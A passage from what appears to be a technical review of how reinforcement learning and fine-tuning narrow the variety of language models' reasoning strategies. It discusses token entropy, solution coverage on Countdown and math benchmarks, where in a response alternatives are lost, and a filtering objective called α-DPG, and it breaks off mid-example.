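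### The fall in token entropy

Researchers often track narrowing with token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. At one position, it is −Σ p log p over all possible tokens. It is 0 if one token is certain, 0.06 if two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in a set of responses.

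Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R on validation problems and entropy H closely followed the curve

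R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. Because the curve ends at zero entropy, it implies a maximum accuracy of b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that these models trade entropy for accuracy and stop improving when it runs out.

Cui and colleagues' explanation resembles the calculation for A and B, applied to tokens. Entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and it rises when training rewards rare ones. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score. They found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

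GRPO's clipping rule also plays a part. It usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20% per set of rollouts, so a rare token in a successful response is still rare when it reaches the limit. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy. When they raised the limit to 28%, entropy increased during training. Less varied training data generally made entropy fall further.

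The curve describes runs without entropy control, and other runs can depart from it. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and finished higher than in the run without the bonus. However, *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance peaked at an intermediate level of entropy, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning.

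When Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, entropy also fell on programming and instruction-following prompts, though by less than on mathematics. This is further evidence that narrowing spreads to kinds of prompt not used in training, at least in the choice of tokens.

Token entropy can understate or overstate the number of strategies a model uses. Suppose a model writes 500-token solutions, and its first token selects one of two equally likely strategies and determines every token after it. Its average entropy is 0.69/500, or about 0.0014 nats per token, so it looks as if the model has collapsed to a single strategy. Another model always uses the same strategy but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every position. Its average entropy is 0.69 nats per token, the highest possible with two options per token.

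Entropy can rise even as one strategy extends its lead over another. In the example with A, B and a wrong outcome, the entropy of the three outcomes rises from 0.90 to 0.96 as accuracy climbs from 40% to 50%, because the wrong outcome becomes less dominant. Meanwhile, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 3.4. Entropy then falls to 0.22 by the time accuracy reaches 99%.

Real models behave in similar ways. Jin and colleagues found that entropy closely tracked the diversity of a model's responses during training, but the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was 0.59 on a set of American competition problems and −0.32 on instruction following. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes training runs in which entropy became too high. Early on, the positions where the model was uncertain held a variety of words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Later they mostly held words from fixed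 solution templates, such as "so" and "let".

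## Where in a response the alternatives are lost

A strategy can disappear from a model's correct responses because the model no longer starts it, or because the model starts it but fails to carry it through. Pass@k and average token entropy can't distinguish these cases, but the remedies differ. A nudge at the beginning of the response could bring back a strategy that the model has only stopped starting, but the model needs more training if it can't complete the strategy.

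In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) separated the two causes with a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. They concluded that training mainly stops the model from starting the alternatives.

### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

In Countdown, also a ModeBench task, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Given 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, it could write 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 or 7 × (9 − 5) − 4.

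Zhou and Li's solver lists every valid expression and merges those that differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products. A second solver that shares no code with the first produced the same lists for all 500 problems they checked. The lists let them calculate solution coverage, the share of a problem's valid solutions that appears in a given number of samples. They could also identify the solutions a model never produced, whereas a judge that sorts sampled responses can identify only the strategies in the sample.

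They grouped the solutions into families by their first number and operator. The first two solutions above belong to the "4 ×" family and the third to the "7 ×" family. The 150 test problems averaged 2.5 families each. A family is a cruder unit than a strategy, because beginning with "4 ×" is more like choosing where to search than choosing a method.

The chance of solving a problem through family b is a product of two factors:

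P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(complete b, having started it)

Suppose a model solves a problem using a particular family of strategies in 0.5% of its responses. It might start with that family 1% of the time and complete half of those attempts, or start with it half the time and complete 1% of them. Writing the opening of such a solution for the model would raise its success rate with that family to 50% in the first case but only 1% in the second.

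### How many solutions disappear

Zhou and Li studied two training runs. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B using PPO with no KL penalty. PPO compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. The second was a GRPO run of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose published checkpoints they tested on 135 problems that they had checked against its training data. Each checkpoint produced 320 samples per problem.

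| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage, 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose more than fivefold and solution coverage fell by two thirds. (Zhou and Li report a gain of more than fiftyfold between these steps, but in their table the gain is that large only when measured from step 25.) In the GRPO run, pass@1 more than tripled and solution coverage fell by 43%.

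The PPO comparison starts at step 50 because the base model wrote fewer than 3% of its responses in the required format. Solution coverage also peaked at step 50, so the later drop reverses an earlier gain, and the final checkpoint covers about as many solutions as the base model did.

Solution coverage fell even on problems the model could still solve, from 56.4% at step 50 to 28.6% at step 275 on the 58 problems it solved at both steps. It solved another 33 problems at step 50 but not at step 275, and no problems at step 275 that it hadn't solved at step 50. Even 2,048 samples per problem recovered none of the 33.

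A length limit may explain part of the PPO result. Training allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but the test cut them off at 256. At step 275, only 29.0% of responses contained a readable answer, and nearly all of those answers were correct, so many of the other responses may have been cut off before the search finished. On the 33 lost problems, no response contained a readable answer. The GRPO test allowed 1,024 tokens, and 94% of the final checkpoint's responses had the right format, so the smaller losses in that run are more reliable evidence.

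### Where the probability falls

To find where in a solution the probability had fallen, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by the solver and calculated how likely an early and a late checkpoint were to produce each token, given the tokens before it. This method works even for solutions that neither checkpoint would ever sample.

In the PPO run, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first operator and by 0.28 nats per token from that operator on, a ratio of 16 to 1. A fall of 4.50 nats makes a token about 90 times less likely, and a fall of 0.28 nats makes it about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11 to 1.

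These ratios exaggerate the contrast because the opening has fewer tokens than the rest of the solution. In the PPO run, the summed log-probability fell by 8.5 nats in the opening and 3.1 nats afterwards, so the opening accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

The solver's text was also unlike the model's own writing from the start. The largest fall came at the first number, which the step-25 checkpoint already gave a typical probability of about 1 in 5,000. Some of the fall could therefore reflect a growing preference for one way of beginning a response, regardless of which number comes next. A more direct test is to write the opening for the model and see whether it can finish the response.

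### Completing solutions that the model no longer starts

For this test, Zhou and Li restated the problem, added an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. They chose up to two families per problem and counted a response as successful only if it reached a valid solution in the chosen family.

| Text supplied | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
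| No opening | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| Whole first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% | 14.3% | 22.5% |

Given the same opening, the late checkpoints succeeded more often than the early ones. Training had therefore made the models better at completing these families but less likely to start many of them. Picking the rest of the calculation at random would succeed about 7% of the time on the PPO test problems.

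The nearly twelvefold increase at PPO step 275, from 1.8% to 21.2%, overstates the opening's effect. The restated problem seems to have disrupted the model, because without an opening only 6.0% of its responses reached any valid solution, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling. The test format did not disrupt the GRPO model in this way. For that model, the opening less than doubled success in the chosen family and lowered the share of responses with any valid solution from 43.4% to 35.4%. The PPO result also depends heavily on the easier problems. On the 82 problems with four numbers, the step-275 checkpoint completed the chosen family only 4.9% of the time.

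The best evidence that a model can stop using a solution it could still complete comes from 28 solution families in the PPO run. Each accounted for at least 5% of openings at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given their openings, the step-275 checkpoint completed these solutions 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 checkpoint (47.5%).

These families had once been fairly common. A separate pool of problems provided a broader set of 276 families that the trained model never sampled. When given the opening, the model completed only 8.7% of them. So it would rarely complete many of the unused families even if it started them. Drawing more samples wouldn't bring the unused families back either. Of 337 families missing from one set of 512 samples, 336 were also missing from a second set.

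Zhou and Li also added openings to the model's own failed attempts on the lost problems. With a workable opening, 22.7% of the continuations reached a valid solution. With nothing added, 11.7% still did, although 2,048 ordinary samples had produced none. Trying again evidently helped even without a new opening, which suggests that choosing the wrong openings was not the only reason the model lost these problems.

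### Why openings narrow while accuracy improves

Under the update rule from the previous section, an opening loses probability if its success rate is below the model's average, and a rarely used opening gains little probability even if it works well.

Zhou and Li use this rule to argue that training should narrow openings more than later steps. But their calculation assumes a fixed success rate after each opening, so it can't show how much later choices would narrow. Openings may narrow more partly because later choices have less variety to lose. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the number of plausible continuations shrinks as a response gets longer, in both base and instruction-tuned models. Early choices are also harder to get right because, as *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) points out, a model must commit to a strategy before it is clear which one will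 succeed.

Zhou and Li attributed 65.5% of the gain in the PPO model's success rate between steps 50 and 275 to better completion of the openings, and 34.5% to a shift towards more successful openings. In principle, a method that kept the openings varied could therefore retain much of the improvement. Later sections cover Zhou and Li's attempts to do this with prompts and saved checkpoints.

### Six mathematics benchmarks

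Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with a complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each response as a stand-in for its opening. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the SimpleRL versions that other researchers had trained from them with reinforcement learning. The table averages results over six benchmarks, from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024, with 64 samples per problem.

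| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of the first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| 7B, SimpleRL | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| 14B, base | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 |
| 14B, SimpleRL | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 |

The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 samples (pass@64) hardly changed. In a test with 256 samples for each of 200 GSM8K problems, the 7B base model wrote an average of 9.0 different first calculations per problem, and the trained model wrote 2.2. Pass@256 was 100% for the base model and 97.5% for the trained one.

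Zhou and Li also scored the same responses with both 7B models. On all six benchmarks, the models' probabilities differed more before the end of the first calculation than after it, by 0.19 to 0.34 nats per token when the results for each model's responses are added together. This excess is far smaller than the gap of several nats per token on Countdown, and it was spread over the early part of the response, with no sharp jump at the first calculation. Some of it may come from changes in style, since the early part includes introductory phrases.

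A problem from GSM8K gives an example of such a change. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5, and has 110 left. How many did he bake last year? One method is to work backwards, with 110 + 5 = 115, then 115 − 15 = 100, and 100 / 2 = 50. Another is to let x be last year's number and solve (2x + 15) − 5 = 110.

Of the 7B base model's 59 correct responses, 10 worked backwards. None of the SimpleRL model's 64 responses did, and 53 set up the equation. If the trained model had still worked backwards as often as the base model, the chance of no such response in 64 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The alternative lost here is more clearly a real strategy than a Countdown family is. But Zhou and Li picked this example as an illustration, and the first calculation is often a poor guide to strategy, because two responses can begin with different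 sums and then follow the same plan.

### Longer solutions

In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow the opening, so a model that starts well has few chances to make a mistake. A solution to a competition problem can run for hundreds of tokens after its first calculation, so a model can still fail to complete it after a good start.

Zhou and Li identified first calculations that the 7B base model had used but the SimpleRL model had not in 64 samples. When they began the SimpleRL model's response with one of these, it reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on the harder MATH500. So it could usually succeed from an opening it no longer chose. The test doesn't show that it carried out the alternative strategy, though, because a model can write "110 + 5 = 115" and still go on to define x and set up the equation.

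To measure the effect of length more directly, Zhou and Li returned to Countdown and gave the PPO model partial solutions to 534 four-number problems. The step-275 checkpoint's advantage over the step-50 checkpoint was smaller when more calculation remained, a small but statistically clear effect. So on long problems, supplying a lost opening may not be enough to recover the solutions that follow from it.

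### Commitment at the first word

A model can start to narrow its options before its first calculation. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token of the response, a word or word fragment that in mathematics is usually something like "First", "Let" or "To". When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems, the most likely first token had an average probability of 65.3%, and the twentieth most likely averaged 0.0013%. Yet accuracy was almost the same when they forced the model to begin with the most likely token (87.69%) or the twentieth (85.41%).

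The first token also affected the rest of the response. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and measured how much the remaining texts differed in meaning. Responses that started from 20 different tokens varied considerably more than ordinary samples. Phrasing also affects such scores, so the result doesn't show how often the first token changes the method.

During GRPO training, the most likely first token became even more likely. It appears in most rollouts, so it also appears in most of the successful ones, and GRPO rewards it there as much as the step that solved the problem.

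### Changes later in the response

Other comparisons confirm that training changes the start of a response most, but they also find important changes later. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Training had barely changed the next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions in one version's responses and 98% in the other's. The average change was largest near the beginning and rose slightly again at the end, but individual responses had large changes scattered throughout.

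The team then let the base model write responses to AIME 2024 problems and replaced its token with the SimpleRL version's wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. About 38 substitutions per response, or less than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of substitutions, so the benefit of training did not come from a single early decision.

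*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The models disagreed most about 5% of the way through a response, often at words that set out a plan. Letting the larger model write the first quarter of the response raised average accuracy from 13.0% to 25.7%. Letting it write only about 4% of the tokens, at the points of strongest disagreement, raised accuracy to 29.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from the difference in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

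Both experiments measured accuracy, not the variety of solutions. Their results are compatible with Zhou and Li's finding that most of the accuracy gain on Countdown came after the opening.

Another way to locate these decisions is to look for tokens about which the model is uncertain, often called forking tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reported that training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them. On 32 mathematics prompts, *What Broke & Why* found that the more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the change that training produced. But entropy is an incomplete guide. The Qwen team found that DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping, also changed choices about which the base model had been confident. A search for uncertain positions could also miss the first token if one choice is much more probable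 than the rest, even though others would work almost as well.

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that narrowing happens mainly at the start. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions and used a language model to merge steps with the same meaning. This produced a tree for each question, with a branch wherever solutions take different next steps. They then compared models fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions with the same models after further training with RLVR. At each of 200 branch points, every model continued the same partial solution 128 times.

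After RLVR, the continuations contained an average of 2.3 fewer distinct next steps for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 fewer for Gemma-3-12B. The most common next step became more frequent, by 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. Since the models received the same partial solutions, differences in how they open a response can't explain these losses. This kind of narrowing may be hard to detect on Countdown because little of the solution remains after the opening.

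Like Zhou and Li, Saha and colleagues found better execution alongside the loss of variety. They trained Qwen3-8B to find paths through mazes, first by imitation and then with RLVR. RLVR raised the probability of turning back at dead ends from 0.7% to 15.4% and the share of mazes solved from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when the researchers blocked moves into walls, the imitation-only model solved 62.6% of the mazes and the RLVR model 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid illegal moves, and once neither model could make them, the one that explored more routes did better.

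## What earlier training stages contribute

Most reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written solutions before reinforcement learning, and many are also trained on preferences. A model that gives near-identical solutions after all these stages may already have done so before reinforcement learning began.

### Coverage falls during fine-tuning

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Dang, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics solutions for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Gemma's solutions to a given GSM8K problem also grew more alike, with fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations.

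The researchers relate the fall in pass@k to how success is spread across problems. If ρ is the chance that one sample solves a given problem, then for two samples their formula gives

pass@2 = 1 − (average of 1 − ρ)² − variance of ρ

A model that solves every problem 60% of the time has a pass@2 of 84%. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass@2 is 60%. Longer SFT moved Gemma towards the second pattern. Its average error fell, but the variance rose, because the model put nearly all its probability on one answer to each problem, whether or not that answer was right.

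Reinforcement learning did not reliably reverse this. When Dang and colleagues trained several of Qwen's SFT checkpoints further with PPO, pass@1 improved, but pass@k at larger k could still fall. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper from the same group, reports that pass@k "fails to recover" with reinforcement learning. In their theory, which uses a simplified model with several equally good strategies, reinforcement learning only keeps the correct strategies in the proportions that SFT left, even with a KL penalty. This is consistent with the results in earlier sections.

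These were small models that saw the same solutions many times. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, pass@k on AIME 2024 grew more slowly towards the end but did not fall.

Long supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make the reinforcement learning that follows less effective. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs and then gave each checkpoint 400 steps of GRPO. Longer SFT raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning but lowered the best pass@10 reached afterwards from 80.6% to 48.1%. Regularising entropy during GRPO did not restore the performance of the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. By step 200, Qwen's pass@1 was 2%, so about 85% of its groups of eight rollouts contained no correct answer and gave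 no training signal. The failure therefore involved low accuracy as well as low variety. The test set had only 40 problems, and the larger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not show this reversal under the same recipe.

### Three training routes from one base model

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the 7-billion-parameter versions to compare three routes from the same base model:

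- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally through reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million further examples, which came from more varied sources and omitted the reasoning. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
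- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
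| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 5 of the 66 points of variety that Instruct lost, and Think regained a little variety at that stage. Instruct's SFT figure is a net loss, because its starting checkpoint had already lost 62%, so training on the broader data restored 24 points.

The averages understate how much diversity reinforcement learning removes on the tasks it rewards. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero's high figure is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because its variants had changed little from the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

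Some of the lost variety came from incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 57% to 64% of the drop remained on mathematics. On two sets of short programming problems, 38% remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. They also removed Think's reasoning before measuring variety, so the scores cover the final write-ups but not the reasoning that led to them.

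### Imitation can also add variety

Comparing the reasoning itself leads to a different conclusion about SFT. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses per problem from published models and grouped similar ones. The table shows the average number of groups among the correct responses for models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
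|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 15.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.3 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 22.2 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 |

A model with more correct responses has more chances to form groups, so SFT's gain partly reflects higher accuracy. The declines under reinforcement learning are stronger evidence because they occurred even though that training generally raises accuracy. The grouping used overlapping strings of characters, so it also counts differences in wording, which are common in long reasoning texts.

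DeepSeek-R1 supplied training data for both these SFT models and Olmo's Think route, where SFT greatly reduced variety. The results are compatible because a model can reason in many ways and still present its final answers in much the same form.

Zhou and Li also compared training routes. The entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.063 to 0.744 nats in the 7B Qwen model trained directly with reinforcement learning, but stayed near its starting level in Olmo 3, at 1.189 after SFT, 1.269 after DPO and 1.137 after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's pass@1 meanwhile rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. On the problem about Henry's cookies, the directly trained Qwen model had stopped working backwards, but Olmo 3 worked backwards in 1 of 64 responses after SFT, 8 after DPO and 6 after reinforcement learning.

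A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions behaved similarly. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on MATH500 from 63.3% to 73.2%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.168 to 1.130. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise accuracy without much narrowing how a model begins its solutions. But the Olmo comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show what SFT removed. The Qwen and Olmo runs also differ in too many other ways to credit SFT with the better outcome.

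### Choices that the training data leaves unexplained

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* proposes that narrowing begins at "forks in the road", places where a written solution takes one of several plausible paths without giving a reason. Its first experiment uses puzzles such as finding g when a = 4, b = a + 3, c = b + 6, d = c + 2, e = a + 5, f = e + 8 and g = f + 1.

Two chains of equations start at a, and only the one through e leads to g. A forward solution calculates e = 9, f = 17 and g = 18, but nothing written before the first step explains why it starts with e and not b. A reverse solution requires no choice between chains because it starts from g and substitutes: g = f + 1 = e + 9 = a + 14 = 18.

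The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 6,400 such puzzles, with ten steps in each chain. Models trained on reverse solutions soon reached near-perfect pass@k and stayed there. When models were trained on forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models became highly confident in their first step even when it was wrong, and reordering the equations in the prompt could change which chain they picked.

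Confidence in one chain can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. Suppose a model never makes an arithmetic error. If it picks each of the two chains half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it instead picks one chain 99% of the time, and that chain is right on 60% of puzzles, its pass@1 rises to 60% but its pass@8 drops to 63%.

In a control experiment, the solutions still ran forward but began by tracing the target back to the right chain. Pass@32 for Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 100% and stayed there through all 16 epochs. Since the direction of the calculation was unchanged, the damage came from the unexplained choice of chain.

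The researchers also ran GRPO on models trained for one epoch on either forward or reverse solutions. Coverage shrank only in the forward case, so GRPO's effect on coverage can depend on the kind of solution the model has learned to write. The comparison is limited, however, because GRPO has little to change in a model that already solves nearly every puzzle. Each puzzle also has only one correct chain, so the experiment shows misplaced certainty rather than one correct strategy displacing another.

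In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on GSM8K solutions, half in prose and half in Python code, both of which can be correct. Each problem had a solution in only one format in one version of the data, and solutions in both formats in the other.

Pass@k at larger k eventually fell sharply when each training problem had solutions in one format, but only slightly when each had both. The models trained on one format per problem came to use almost only prose or almost only code on any given test problem. Olmo-7B showed the same pattern. A balanced dataset can still teach a model to commit to one format on each problem because SFT rewards the model for predicting the solution it sees. If a problem always appears with code, the best prediction is code every time, even though nothing in the problem calls for it, whereas the best prediction for a problem that appears with both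 formats is an even split.

### How reinforcement learning uses two strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with the digits replaced by arbitrary symbols, so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not simply rely on what it had already learned. In evaluation problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result, while in inversion problems it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number.

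Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. Either strategy can in principle solve both types of problem, but the less suitable one requires solving an equation. The researchers fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, using problems with two to five operations, and then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems.

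| Solutions in SFT | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Evaluation, after | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

After SFT, the model that could use both strategies used one or the other at random. Within about 40 steps of GRPO, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The other models never acquired the strategy they lacked. When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, forward reasoning rose to the same share of responses, so a strategy can become dominant simply because it suits more of the problems.

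This is the useful kind of narrowing described in the background section. The number of strategies per problem would fall here, although the model still uses both.

The task made that choice unusually easy to learn. A model can tell the type of question from its wording, and the wrong strategy usually fails on long problems. The result doesn't carry over to problems where both strategies work, where the update rule favours the strategy the model already uses more often.

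Even with the mixed model, the outcome depended on the training settings. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated GRPO on this model with a learning rate five times higher, using four combinations of group size and KL penalty. One run reached a reward of 96%, but the other three ended between 51% and 54%, about the level of a model that knows one strategy. They do not report which strategies those runs used. The SFT data was the same, so the difference must come from the reinforcement learning.

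### Weighing data against algorithm

Zhou and Li tested whether more varied demonstrations preserve more solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with one, two, four or eight solutions per puzzle, spread across different openings. For comparison, the last row shows the final GRPO checkpoint from the previous section, which started from the same model.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage, 320 samples |
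|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 solution per puzzle | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
| SFT, 2 solutions | 22.1% | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| SFT, 4 solutions | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| SFT, 8 solutions | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain in coverage, because coverage still rose between four and eight solutions while pass@1 fell. For the comparison with GRPO, Zhou and Li tried to select SFT checkpoints with the same accuracy as the GRPO model, but none came close enough to show how much coverage SFT would keep at that accuracy (42.9%).

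The kind of variety in the fine-tuning data matters too. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote solutions with rules of algebra and logic, for example by replacing a(b + c) with ab + ac, and checked the results with a symbolic solver. Models fine-tuned on these solutions were more accurate after GRPO than models fine-tuned on paraphrases. Many of the rewrites are small changes to a calculation, so the result is stronger evidence for varying the steps than for varying the overall strategy.

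Varied SFT data does not by itself stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model. Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 steps, and its token entropy averaged 0.085 nats over the last 100. They do not report its solution coverage, and entropy is an imperfect measure of strategy diversity, but a value that low suggests that the model's token choices had again become nearly deterministic.

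Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning is necessary for narrowing. Dang and colleagues observed it in SFT alone, and the Qwen models trained directly with reinforcement learning narrowed without a separate SFT stage. In the Olmo models, most of the measured loss of variety in final answers came before reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement learning causes narrowing is stronger for reasoning strategies. Starting from the same model, it often reduced the number of strategies, while SFT on a strong model's solutions increased their variety. Better SFT data can teach a model more strategies and make it use them more evenly. But keeping those strategies through a long reinforcement learning run probably also requires changing the reinforcement learning itself, unless each strategy suits a recognisably different kind of problem.

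## Filtering: training towards the base model's correct answers

The standard objective rewards correct answers but has little influence on how a model divides its probability among them. Kruszewski and colleagues start from the division they want, which is the filtered model described earlier, and train the policy to match it. For a problem with base model b and verifier v, the target probability of response y is

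p(y) = b(y) v(y) / Z

where Z is the acceptance rate, the chance that a response from the base model passes the verifier. Incorrect responses have a target of zero, and correct ones keep their relative odds. The approach is older than RLVR. As Dymetman notes, researchers used a target of this kind in 2021 to make a language model's text meet set conditions.

### Measuring the distance to the target

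Training needs a measure of how far the policy is from the target. Forward KL remains finite here, but reverse KL doesn't work because it divides the policy's probability by the target's, which is zero for wrong answers. Any probability the policy gives a wrong answer therefore makes reverse KL infinite. Dymetman points out that this happens with every standard language model, because such models give every sequence of tokens some probability.

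Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures called α-divergences, which lie between the two:

D_α = [1 − Σ_y π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

The divergence approaches the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. The value of α determines how heavily the divergence penalizes producing wrong answers relative to failing to produce correct ones.

In one of the paper's examples, a problem has two correct answers, each with a target probability of 50%, and one wrong answer. A varied policy gives each correct answer 33% of the time and the wrong answer 34% of the time. A concentrated policy gives the correct answers 80% and 10% of the time, and the wrong answer 10% of the time. With α near 0, the varied policy is closer to the target (a divergence of 0.42 against 0.57). At α = 0.9, the concentrated policy is much closer (1.33 against 3.47), because wrong answers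 now count for more than the uneven split.

### How α-DPG works

The training algorithm, α-DPG, is a policy gradient method with a different reward. In the earlier example, the base model uses mode A in 20% of its responses and mode B in 0.2%, and the rest are wrong, so the target is 99.01% for A and 0.99% for B. For simplicity, suppose that each mode is a single response, and that partway through training the policy produces A 60% of the time, B 0.1% and wrong answers otherwise.

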